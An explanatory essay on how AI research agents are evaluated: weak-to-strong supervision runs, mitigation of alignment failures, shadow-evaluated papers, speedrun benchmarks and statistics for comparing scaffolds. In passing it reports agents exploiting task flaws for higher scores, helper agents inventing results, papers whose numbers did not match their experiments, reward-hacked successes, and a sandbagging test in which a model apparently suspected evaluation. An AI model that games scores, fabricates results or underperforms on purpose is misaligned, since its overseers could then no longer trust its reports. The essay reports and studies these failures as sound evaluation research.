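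The study contains no such measurement. Wen and colleagues report the finding among preliminary results from their development logs and describe these as "not validated at full scale". They say the pattern was consistent across many development runs but do not give the scores, the number of runs or the budgets.

Their explanation is plausible. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow still required the agent to plan and run full training. Without the workflow, agents first designed a small experiment to check the assumption. But this may be a fault of one workflow rather than of workflows in general. A designer could add a step for checking assumptions, just as one could have added a repair step to the fixed pipeline in AutoExperiment.

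Wen and colleagues make a similar argument against evolutionary search, the kind of fixed loop that AlphaEvolve uses. If training becomes unstable and the score collapses, selection based only on the score may discard a good idea. An agent can read the training log, correct a setting and run the experiment again. This is a good reason to expect agents to do better when failures leave useful evidence, but the study gives no figures for this comparison either.

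### Assigned and unassigned directions

The evidence about starting directions is better because Wen and colleagues ran a full-scale comparison. A second team of nine agents worked on the same problem without assigned directions. It progressed more slowly, and Anthropic says its best score was almost triple the human baseline of 0.23, which would be just under 0.69. The team with assigned directions reached 0.97.

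The researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they measured how evenly the active agents were spread across the families, using the same entropy formula as the MLE-bench study. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If seven work on one family and the other two each work on a family of their own, it is about 1 bit. If all nine work on the same family, it is zero.

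The unassigned agents soon crowded into a few families, including self-training, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. The assigned agents stayed spread out.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, agents in a team read each other's findings, so nine agents are not nine independent trials, and the experiment in effect compares one team with another. Second, the assigned directions gave the agents both variety and human suggestions. The researchers did not run a third team with a single shared human suggestion, which could have separated the two effects.

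More detailed direction may not help. In the development runs, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the agents made much less progress. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded principled but did not work. The researchers give no numbers for this result.

The free agents that scored 0.97 had received some strategy from people, so a claim about what the model achieves when it also chooses its own direction should use the lower score.

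### What a score of 0.97 shows

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score on the test data each time. The test data therefore guided development, and 0.97 is the best of many attempts. Some agents also raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the task, although Anthropic disqualified such entries when it detected them.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new data, where the task was to judge whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They could change a method's settings but not the method itself. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on coding. It relied heavily on judgements the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

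Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using data about which chat answers are more helpful. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects labels that are probably wrong. The best version gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels well. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the preferences too simply, by only having the model choose between A and B in a single token.

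Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the method that Wen and colleagues identify as the one tested had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore leaves open whether the best method would work in production, though it does show that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one.

A larger uncertainty is whether results on this problem carry over to the one it stands for, which is supervising AI systems more capable than people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. The agents had to raise the PGR, which is a crisp task, but did not have to decide whether the resulting method would help people supervise more capable systems, which is a fuzzy one. One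 reason for doubt, given by Burns and colleagues, is that today's strong models learned from text that already contains human-level work, so drawing out their abilities may be easier than drawing out superhuman ones.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a follow-up on problems closer to everyday AI safety work. Agents tried to make small open models less prone to ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

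This time the agents followed a more structured procedure, though they still chose the training method and the data. Each attempt was a fresh session in which the agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard, ranked several possible methods and wrote a short paper on its first choice. A monitoring model then had to approve the code. Training took about 30 minutes, and the agent posted its result before starting again. The study shows that agents can make progress under a partly prescribed procedure, but it can't show whether the structure helped or hurt, because the task and the model had also changed.

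The score resembles the PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined the shares with a geometric mean:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The scoring rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 32%, although its ordinary average is 55%. If a method fails to improve results on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

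The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The methods that produced these gains may also have weakened the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged those abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version with full appendices, reports that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

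### Comparing the agents with people

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers then turned the ideas into code and tested them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

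The people had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

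People did surprisingly well on the jailbreak task. Chen and colleagues report that the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap, but the agents took 14.5 hours of experiments to beat it, even though the person who proposed it could not test it. The agents' advantage on this task came from continuing to experiment, and they eventually closed 67% of the gap.

Averages can also exaggerate the difference. In a short summary of the study, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages six individual proposals. When Anthropic compares the best method from each group, the agents' method is only 20% ahead.

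### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed human direction, by starting 30 runs with one human idea each and 30 without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully first, and could then change it or replace it with something better. Both groups performed about equally well. Each behaviour had only one to seven runs of each kind, so the pooled result is more informative than the result for any single behaviour.

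The comparison tests only whether an additional idea from an experienced researcher makes a better starting point than one the agent chooses. It does not show that human ideas are useless to agents, because agents in both groups read the same published research, which is full of human ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tested variety directly, on jailbreaks. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different idea. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for the shared-idea teams, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

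This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting directions helped. One possible reason is that the April directions were vague enough for agents to keep following them while changing methods, whereas the August ideas were specific and agents had permission to abandon them. The August agents also had a newer model and a survey of methods known to work, which may have left less for people to add. The difference between two teams in April may also have been partly luck.

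Chen and colleagues' test of the August scaffold shows that luck can play a large role. They removed parts of the scaffold and ran the sycophancy task once in each condition.

| Setup | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 23.3% |
| Agents cannot see each other's results | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a saved literature survey | 29.4% |

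When the researchers repeated a condition, its score varied by more than the gaps between conditions, so the benefits the table seems to show from sharing results and reading a survey may be due to chance. The researchers would need many more runs to know which parts of the scaffold matter.

In August, how widely teams explored did not correlate with their scores across the ten behaviours. Teams made about 80% of their total progress in the first quarter of a run. The researchers also tried forcing agents to be original by rejecting any method that a judging model did not rate as surprising. On sycophancy, this raised the score, but the resulting model behaved worse in a separate audit. On power seeking, the score was about the same and the model behaved much better. Each result comes from one run, so they don't establish whether originality helps.

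### From a research score to a production model

The August study also shows why success on one dataset is weak evidence that a method generalizes. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became easier to attack. Similarly, three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark produced methods with almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

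Even when methods are scored on several benchmarks, the top-ranked ones may be little safer than those in the middle of the leaderboard. The researchers audited methods of different ranks with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and scores the response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard. The audit covered only four methods for each of the two behaviours, so it cannot rule out small further gains among higher-ranked methods.

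In the final trial, the agents worked directly on a production model, so they did not have to transfer a method from a small one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could create training data but could not change the training method. They tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model.

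This is a much better result than the 0.5 points on Sonnet 4, but it measures something narrower than general alignment. The agents were trying to improve their Petri score, and the 65% is also a Petri score. The trial covered only the study's ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

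## Unpublished research questions graded by their authors

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers chose their own methods but received an automatic score for how well each one worked. Many research questions have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such questions and had experts grade the agents' papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the experts rejected both papers.

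### How a shadow evaluation works

In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public. The agent researches the question and writes a paper, which the original authors grade as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have learned the findings in training and cannot look them up. The graders have spent months on the same question, so they can judge in detail whether the agent made progress.

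Kirgis and colleagues offer this method as an alternative to blind peer review, which some developers have used to test AI-written papers. An acceptance is hard to interpret because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

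Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had a computer with internet access, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for GPUs. They had five days to work, later extended to six. The agents could start helper agents and check their remaining money and time. One helper saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee, and the agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

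People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline, and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

### Two questions and two rejections

One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether people can break personas down into traits, then measure and control those traits by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent trained small models towards five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, and treated each resulting change in the weights as that trait's direction.

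The work went wrong early. The agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five, when the first method had given some basic positive results. It had also aimed to show that the traits affected behaviour it had not trained, but dropped that claim after one early test found no effect. A later comparison with a rival technique on an equal training budget overturned the paper's main claim.

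The grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, objected that the traits looked hand-picked. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Africa did find it significant that a model could take on the style associated with emergent misalignment without giving very misaligned answers. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

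The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that takes a table of labelled examples together with new cases and predicts the missing labels without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new cases differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has actually fallen, and that relies on a property specific to this kind of model.

This agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using tables it had altered. With more than 100 hours left, it began to argue that no such alarm was possible. In its paper, the agent concluded that signals from inside the model do not help and proposed a simpler alarm based on the model's predictions.

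Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, said it committed a "proof by example" fallacy by inferring a general impossibility from a few failed signals. Nguyen also found that the simpler alarm repeated earlier work. The alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
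| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Share of model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents' own reviewing helpers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the experts made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent restarted its project, although either could have handed the question to a new helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again.

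The agents did much better at engineering. They fixed faulty graphics-processor setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid or misrepresented results in its paper. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents' failures were in judging evidence, changing course and deciding when to stop, which are all part of open-ended reasoning. The original authors had already framed much of the problem by writing the question.

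### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample. If an agent succeeded at such questions half the time, it would still fail both one time in four. Two failures rule out, at the usual 5% level, only a success rate p above the value at which

(1 − p)² = 0.05

which is about 78%. The grades carry more information than this count, because neither paper came near acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that the same kinds of failure appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots with Claude's reasoning mode switched off. The pilots used the same two questions, however, so they say little about other kinds of research.

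The graders might have preferred their own answers, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and the core team that ran it included a co-author of the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and that other experts can inspect them. At the time of publication, other experts could inspect only the personas paper, because the original TabPFN paper was still unpublished and the team withheld the agent's version.

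Some of the faults don't depend on a grader's taste. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected them without review for that alone. The AI reviewers, which had no competing answer to defend, also raised many of the experts' criticisms. Africa did remark that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, but noted that he would leave this comment out of a real review.

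The scaffold's sessions also kept crashing because of a conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's reasoning models, and each restart erased the context the agent had built up. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the crashes mattered little, because the two runs did not differ in quality despite the difference in crashes. This is weak evidence, since the run with more crashes got the lower grade. Lost context could also help explain why both agents forgot instructions about page limits and exploration time.

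Their better reply is another run on the TabPFN question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which the bug could not affect. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution, but it did better in finding a dataset with a real change in the data. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from Nguyen for this run, so the assessment is their own.

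Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of the study's collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure; three answered yes, eight maybe and one no. The survey took place before the main runs, so these answers are forecasts rather than explanations of what went wrong. Nine of 11 respondents also expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did.

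The team's views could have influenced how it designed the study and read the logs. Some core members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. The team disclosed this, recruited collaborators with other expectations, and used the pilots to improve the scaffold. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they would like people with opposing views to join the core team for future evaluations.

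The task may have encouraged the negative TabPFN paper, because the agent had to submit something and could not report that it had no answer. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher would still have changed course much earlier.

They planned follow-ups with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The two rejections are therefore evidence about agents from mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

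### Open-world evaluations and CRUX

Shadow evaluations are a form of open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an agent a long, realistic task and closely read what it did to assess it. Open-world evaluations cover a handful of tasks, while a benchmark might cover hundreds. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* reviews ten of them from a single year and introduces CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that plans to run them regularly, with members from government, universities and nonprofits. Arvind Narayanan, one of its leaders, told Princeton University that many teams had started such evaluations at about the same time, and that this suggested "pent-up demand" for new approaches.

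In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves steps that coding benchmarks usually leave out, such as signing the app. Claude Opus 4.6, also running in OpenClaw, succeeded. The app task was long and realistic, but it had a clear end point, since the app either appeared in the store or did not. The research questions had no such end point, which is one plausible reason a newer model did worse on them in a similar scaffold.

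Graders can object to faults that nobody thought to write into a scoring program. A program could have measured how well the TabPFN alarm worked, but it would not have detected that the paper's main conclusion did not follow from its experiments. Graders who read the logs can also see when a project went wrong. The final TabPFN paper alone would suggest that the agent had no good idea, but the logs show that it started with reasonable ideas and dropped them after weak tests. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

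The method is labour-intensive, and the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs. Each paper had only one expert review, so nobody knows how much another expert's grade would have differed. A single overall grade from 1 to 6 also cannot separate two models of similar ability. Readers can explain the same log differently, and the study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became locked into an early conclusion.

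AI reviewers might eventually make this kind of grading cheaper. They correctly rejected the agents' drafts, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good agent-written paper to test them on, so the reviewers may reject everything.

### A free agent with a fixed target

An agent can be free to choose its method even when its goal is a single number. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model efficiently. The track used here fixes the model and its training data, but entrants can change the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), its schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings. They aim to reach a validation loss (a measure of error on unseen text) of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible.

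In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs of this task across 18 models. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for them, gave each agent eight graphics processors, a page of rules and no internet access, and told it to keep beating its best result without asking for help. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times on fixed random seeds and reach an average loss slightly below the target, which made a lucky pass very unlikely.

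The agents began from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. The share of the gap that an agent closed is

share = (3,290 − steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

| Model and scaffold | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
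| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

For most setups, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising after about a day, so these are best results. Two runs of the same setup typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance, as could the difference between Kimi K3's two scaffolds. Most of Fable's advantage appeared later, in a run that lasted three times as long.

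The agents mostly found the same ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped a family of methods after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Opus 5 set a new best result by retuning a setting it had already tuned. Fable found pairs of changes that helped when combined, even though each hurt on its own.

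Prime Intellect also gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the random noise. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. A fixed loop would have made most of these decisions by rule, so the speedrun tests part of open-ended reasoning.

This kind of test does not measure whether an agent can decide what would count as an answer. A tester can change how much freedom the agent has to choose a method without changing how open the question is, and vice versa.

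| | Fixed target | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed method | A search loop that packs circles | A scripted pipeline that writes research papers |
| Free method | An agent on the NanoGPT speedrun | An agent in a shadow evaluation |

Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both settings where agents chose their own methods. It closed 39% of the gap to the human record on the speedrun and wrote the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. These results have no common scale, and the scaffolds and instructions differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an open question. Judging from the logs, an open question may matter partly because it gives agents less useful feedback. Agents in both settings gave up on ideas after weak tests, but the speedrun agents could use a trusted number to check whether a second attempt had worked. Agents in the shadow evaluations had only the reviews,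 from which they could learn that a paper was inadequate but not which abandoned idea deserved another try.

Agents rarely produced new ideas even when the target was fixed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents could read other people's entries online. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. The project used about 10,000 training runs and 100 human interventions, most of them only checks on progress. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither Claude nor Codex could improve on the baseline.

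GPT-5.5's two runs give a rough idea of how much the agents relied on published work. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could use human entries and Claude's findings, and 3,234 in August without the internet. It also had much less time in August, which explains some of the difference. A record in a public contest can therefore depend heavily on work by people who had no involvement with the agent.

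### Whole papers on questions the agents chose

The shadow agents received their questions from experts, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Their scaffold, ResearchArena, gives an agent a field, such as computer vision or operating-system design, and a short guide to what it must deliver at each stage. The agent then finds a question, runs experiments and writes a paper. Codex running GPT-5.4, Kimi Code running K2.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6 each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

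The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that sees only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an encouraging average of 5.45 out of 10. Papers by people averaged 5.59 if ICLR, another leading conference, had accepted them and 5.34 if it had rejected them. But the tool barely separates good papers from bad ones. Its averages for the accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers had put the same two groups 1.52 points apart. The shadow agents gave the tool's praise too much weight, even though it was the most lenient reviewer available to them.

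Scores fell when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Claude Code lost 0.85 points and Codex 0.42, which cut Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. The reviewers this time were the same three agents that had written the papers, so Zhang and colleagues also checked every paper by hand. The reported numbers did not match the experimental output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex's main weakness was running experiments too small to support a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

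The shadow evaluations found no such fabrication in the final papers. They used a newer Claude model, a far larger budget and a main agent told to check its helpers' work, and any of these could explain the difference. In either kind of test, graders need the code and logs, because a polished manuscript can hide invented results.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

OpenAI measures its agents on the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure is more relevant to everyday research than a benchmark score because the tasks come from real users. But the tasks are much smaller than a research project, and the researcher has usually decided what needs doing.

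*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a trained model. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, engineering was the agents' strength. The two results can both be right, because code that works for one experiment has to meet a lower standard than code in a company's core systems.

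The 46% depends on what researchers choose to delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rate will understate the progress, and if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, it will overstate it. It also depends on how OpenAI counts unclear cases. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a share u of tasks is uncertain and agents succeed at a share s of the rest, the true success rate lies between

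s × (1 − u) and s × (1 − u) + u

If s = 46% and a fifth of tasks are uncertain, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The September report also found that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A success rate that includes those tasks measures what a researcher and an agent can do together, so it must be kept separate from the rate for agents working alone.

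## How to design a comparison and state what it shows

Testers should decide what they want to claim about a model before they choose a scaffold, because a score that supports one claim may not support another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates comparisons between models from estimates of what a model can do at its best, because they need different setups. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. Testers of research agents often also want to claim that a model cannot do something or that it reasons in an open-ended way, and both claims are harder to support.

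### Four claims and what would defeat them

| Claim | Design that supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A beats model B under equal conditions | The same tasks, scoring, budget and scaffolds for both, chosen in advance | A lead small enough to be chance, or a scaffold that suits one model better |
| This system can do the task | The strongest realistic setup, with repeated runs | Reward hacking, a leaked answer or undisclosed human help |
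| This model cannot do the task | Several strong setups, budgets raised until scores level off, and proof that the task is solvable | One genuine success in any setup |
| This model reasons in an open-ended way | A setup that leaves the relevant decisions to the model and records them | A scaffold, hint or remembered solution that supplied the decisions |

NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model the same way when comparing them, but not always to use the same prompt. If a prompt works badly with a model, the result reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt. OpenAI suggests Codex, its open-source product, as one scaffold that testers could hold constant. But OpenAI tunes Codex for its own models, so a tester comparing models from several companies should add at least one scaffold from another developer.

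One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do a task, although it may still be too unreliable or expensive to use. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c ÷ p. At $20 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $400, provided someone can recognise a success. Apparent successes may not be genuine. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI cites, the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers identified successes that came from reward hacking.

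A claim that a model cannot do something is much harder to support. Twenty failures in 20 independent attempts rule out only success rates above about 14%, by the same calculation as for the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. That result applies only to the setup tested, and a larger budget might change it. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound.

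The task may also be broken. *Harbor-Index* is a set of agent tasks on which no tested pair of model and scaffold passes 30%, and its developers spent most of their effort distinguishing model limits from task defects. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but the result is less reassuring because in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. Usually a tester can say only that the model did not succeed with the setups and budgets tried.

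A claim about open-ended reasoning depends on the test's construct validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure), which is often weak. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, so it does not cover most of the agent benchmarks now in use.

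Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately. For open-ended reasoning, a tester could give separate scores for how well a model framed the problem, judged evidence, changed course and decided when to stop. They also describe discriminant validity, which means that a test should not correlate strongly with tests of different abilities. If many models' scores as open-ended agents correlated strongly with their scores in a fixed loop, the open-ended test would provide little evidence of a separate ability.

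### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester gives two models 100 tasks, once in a fixed loop and once as free agents. The table shows how many tasks each model solves, using invented numbers.

| | Fixed loop | Free agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Model B | 58 | 70 | +12 |
| B's lead over A | −2 | +20 | +22 |

A leads by two points in the loop, and B leads by 20 as a free agent. The difference between these leads is the interaction, which measures how much more B benefits from the change of scaffold than A does:

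(70 − 50) − (58 − 60) = 22 points

The variance of a score p on n tasks is p(1 − p) ÷ n. If the four results are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the interaction is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.097

or 9.7 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 3 to 41 points. The scaffold probably does affect the two models differently, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

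The data do not show that the ranking reverses, because a reversal requires A to be truly better in the loop, and A's two-point lead there has a standard error of 7 points. B's 20-point lead as a free agent is much better supported, with an interval from 7 to 33. The tester also cannot be sure that working as a free agent made A perform worse, because the interval for A's ten-point drop runs from −24 to +4.

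The calculation above treats the four results as if they came from four separate sets of tasks. Running both models on the same tasks in both scaffolds usually gives a more precise estimate, because some tasks are easy or hard in every setup and this shared variation cancels out. The tester calculates the interaction for each task, averages the 100 values and divides their standard deviation by √100 to get the standard error. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 9.7 to about 6.9 points, and the interval narrows to roughly 8 to 36.

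Repeated runs reduce a different source of error. With one run, the tester cannot distinguish a task that B reliably solves from one that B solved by luck. With n tasks and k runs of each task in each setup, the standard error is

√[(V_task + V_run ÷ k) ÷ n]

V_task is the variance in the true interaction between tasks, and V_run is the variance from luck in individual runs. If V_run makes up two thirds of the total variance with single runs, running each of the original 100 tasks three times would cut the standard error from 6.9 to 5.1 points. Using the same number of attempts to run three times as many tasks once each would cut it to 4.0, the lowest it could get with any number of extra runs on the original 100 tasks.

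Repeated runs still make sense when new tasks take a lot of work to build, and they are the only way to measure reliability. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task and deliberately introduced errors into the agents' tools. The share of tasks that agents passed at least once barely changed, but the share they passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Repeated runs also guard against rankings that depend on the number of runs, as the rankings of the search loops OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve did.

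A generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression, can estimate these sources of variation and the difficulty of each task together. NIST, the US standards agency, applied such models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Those benchmarks were sets of questions, however, and a few long agent tasks would provide much less data.

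The tester should estimate in advance how many tasks the comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the 5% level, its true size has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 100 tasks and independent results, that size is 27 points. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 740 tasks, or 370 if all four setups share the same tasks and the correlation is again 0.5.

### Setting up the comparison

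Testers should run every model in every scaffold to catch rankings that hold in only one. In the invented example, a tester who used only the loop would conclude that the models were about equally good. With just one loop and one agent scaffold, the 22 points might reflect a peculiarity of either, so a general claim about fixed loops and free agents needs several of each.

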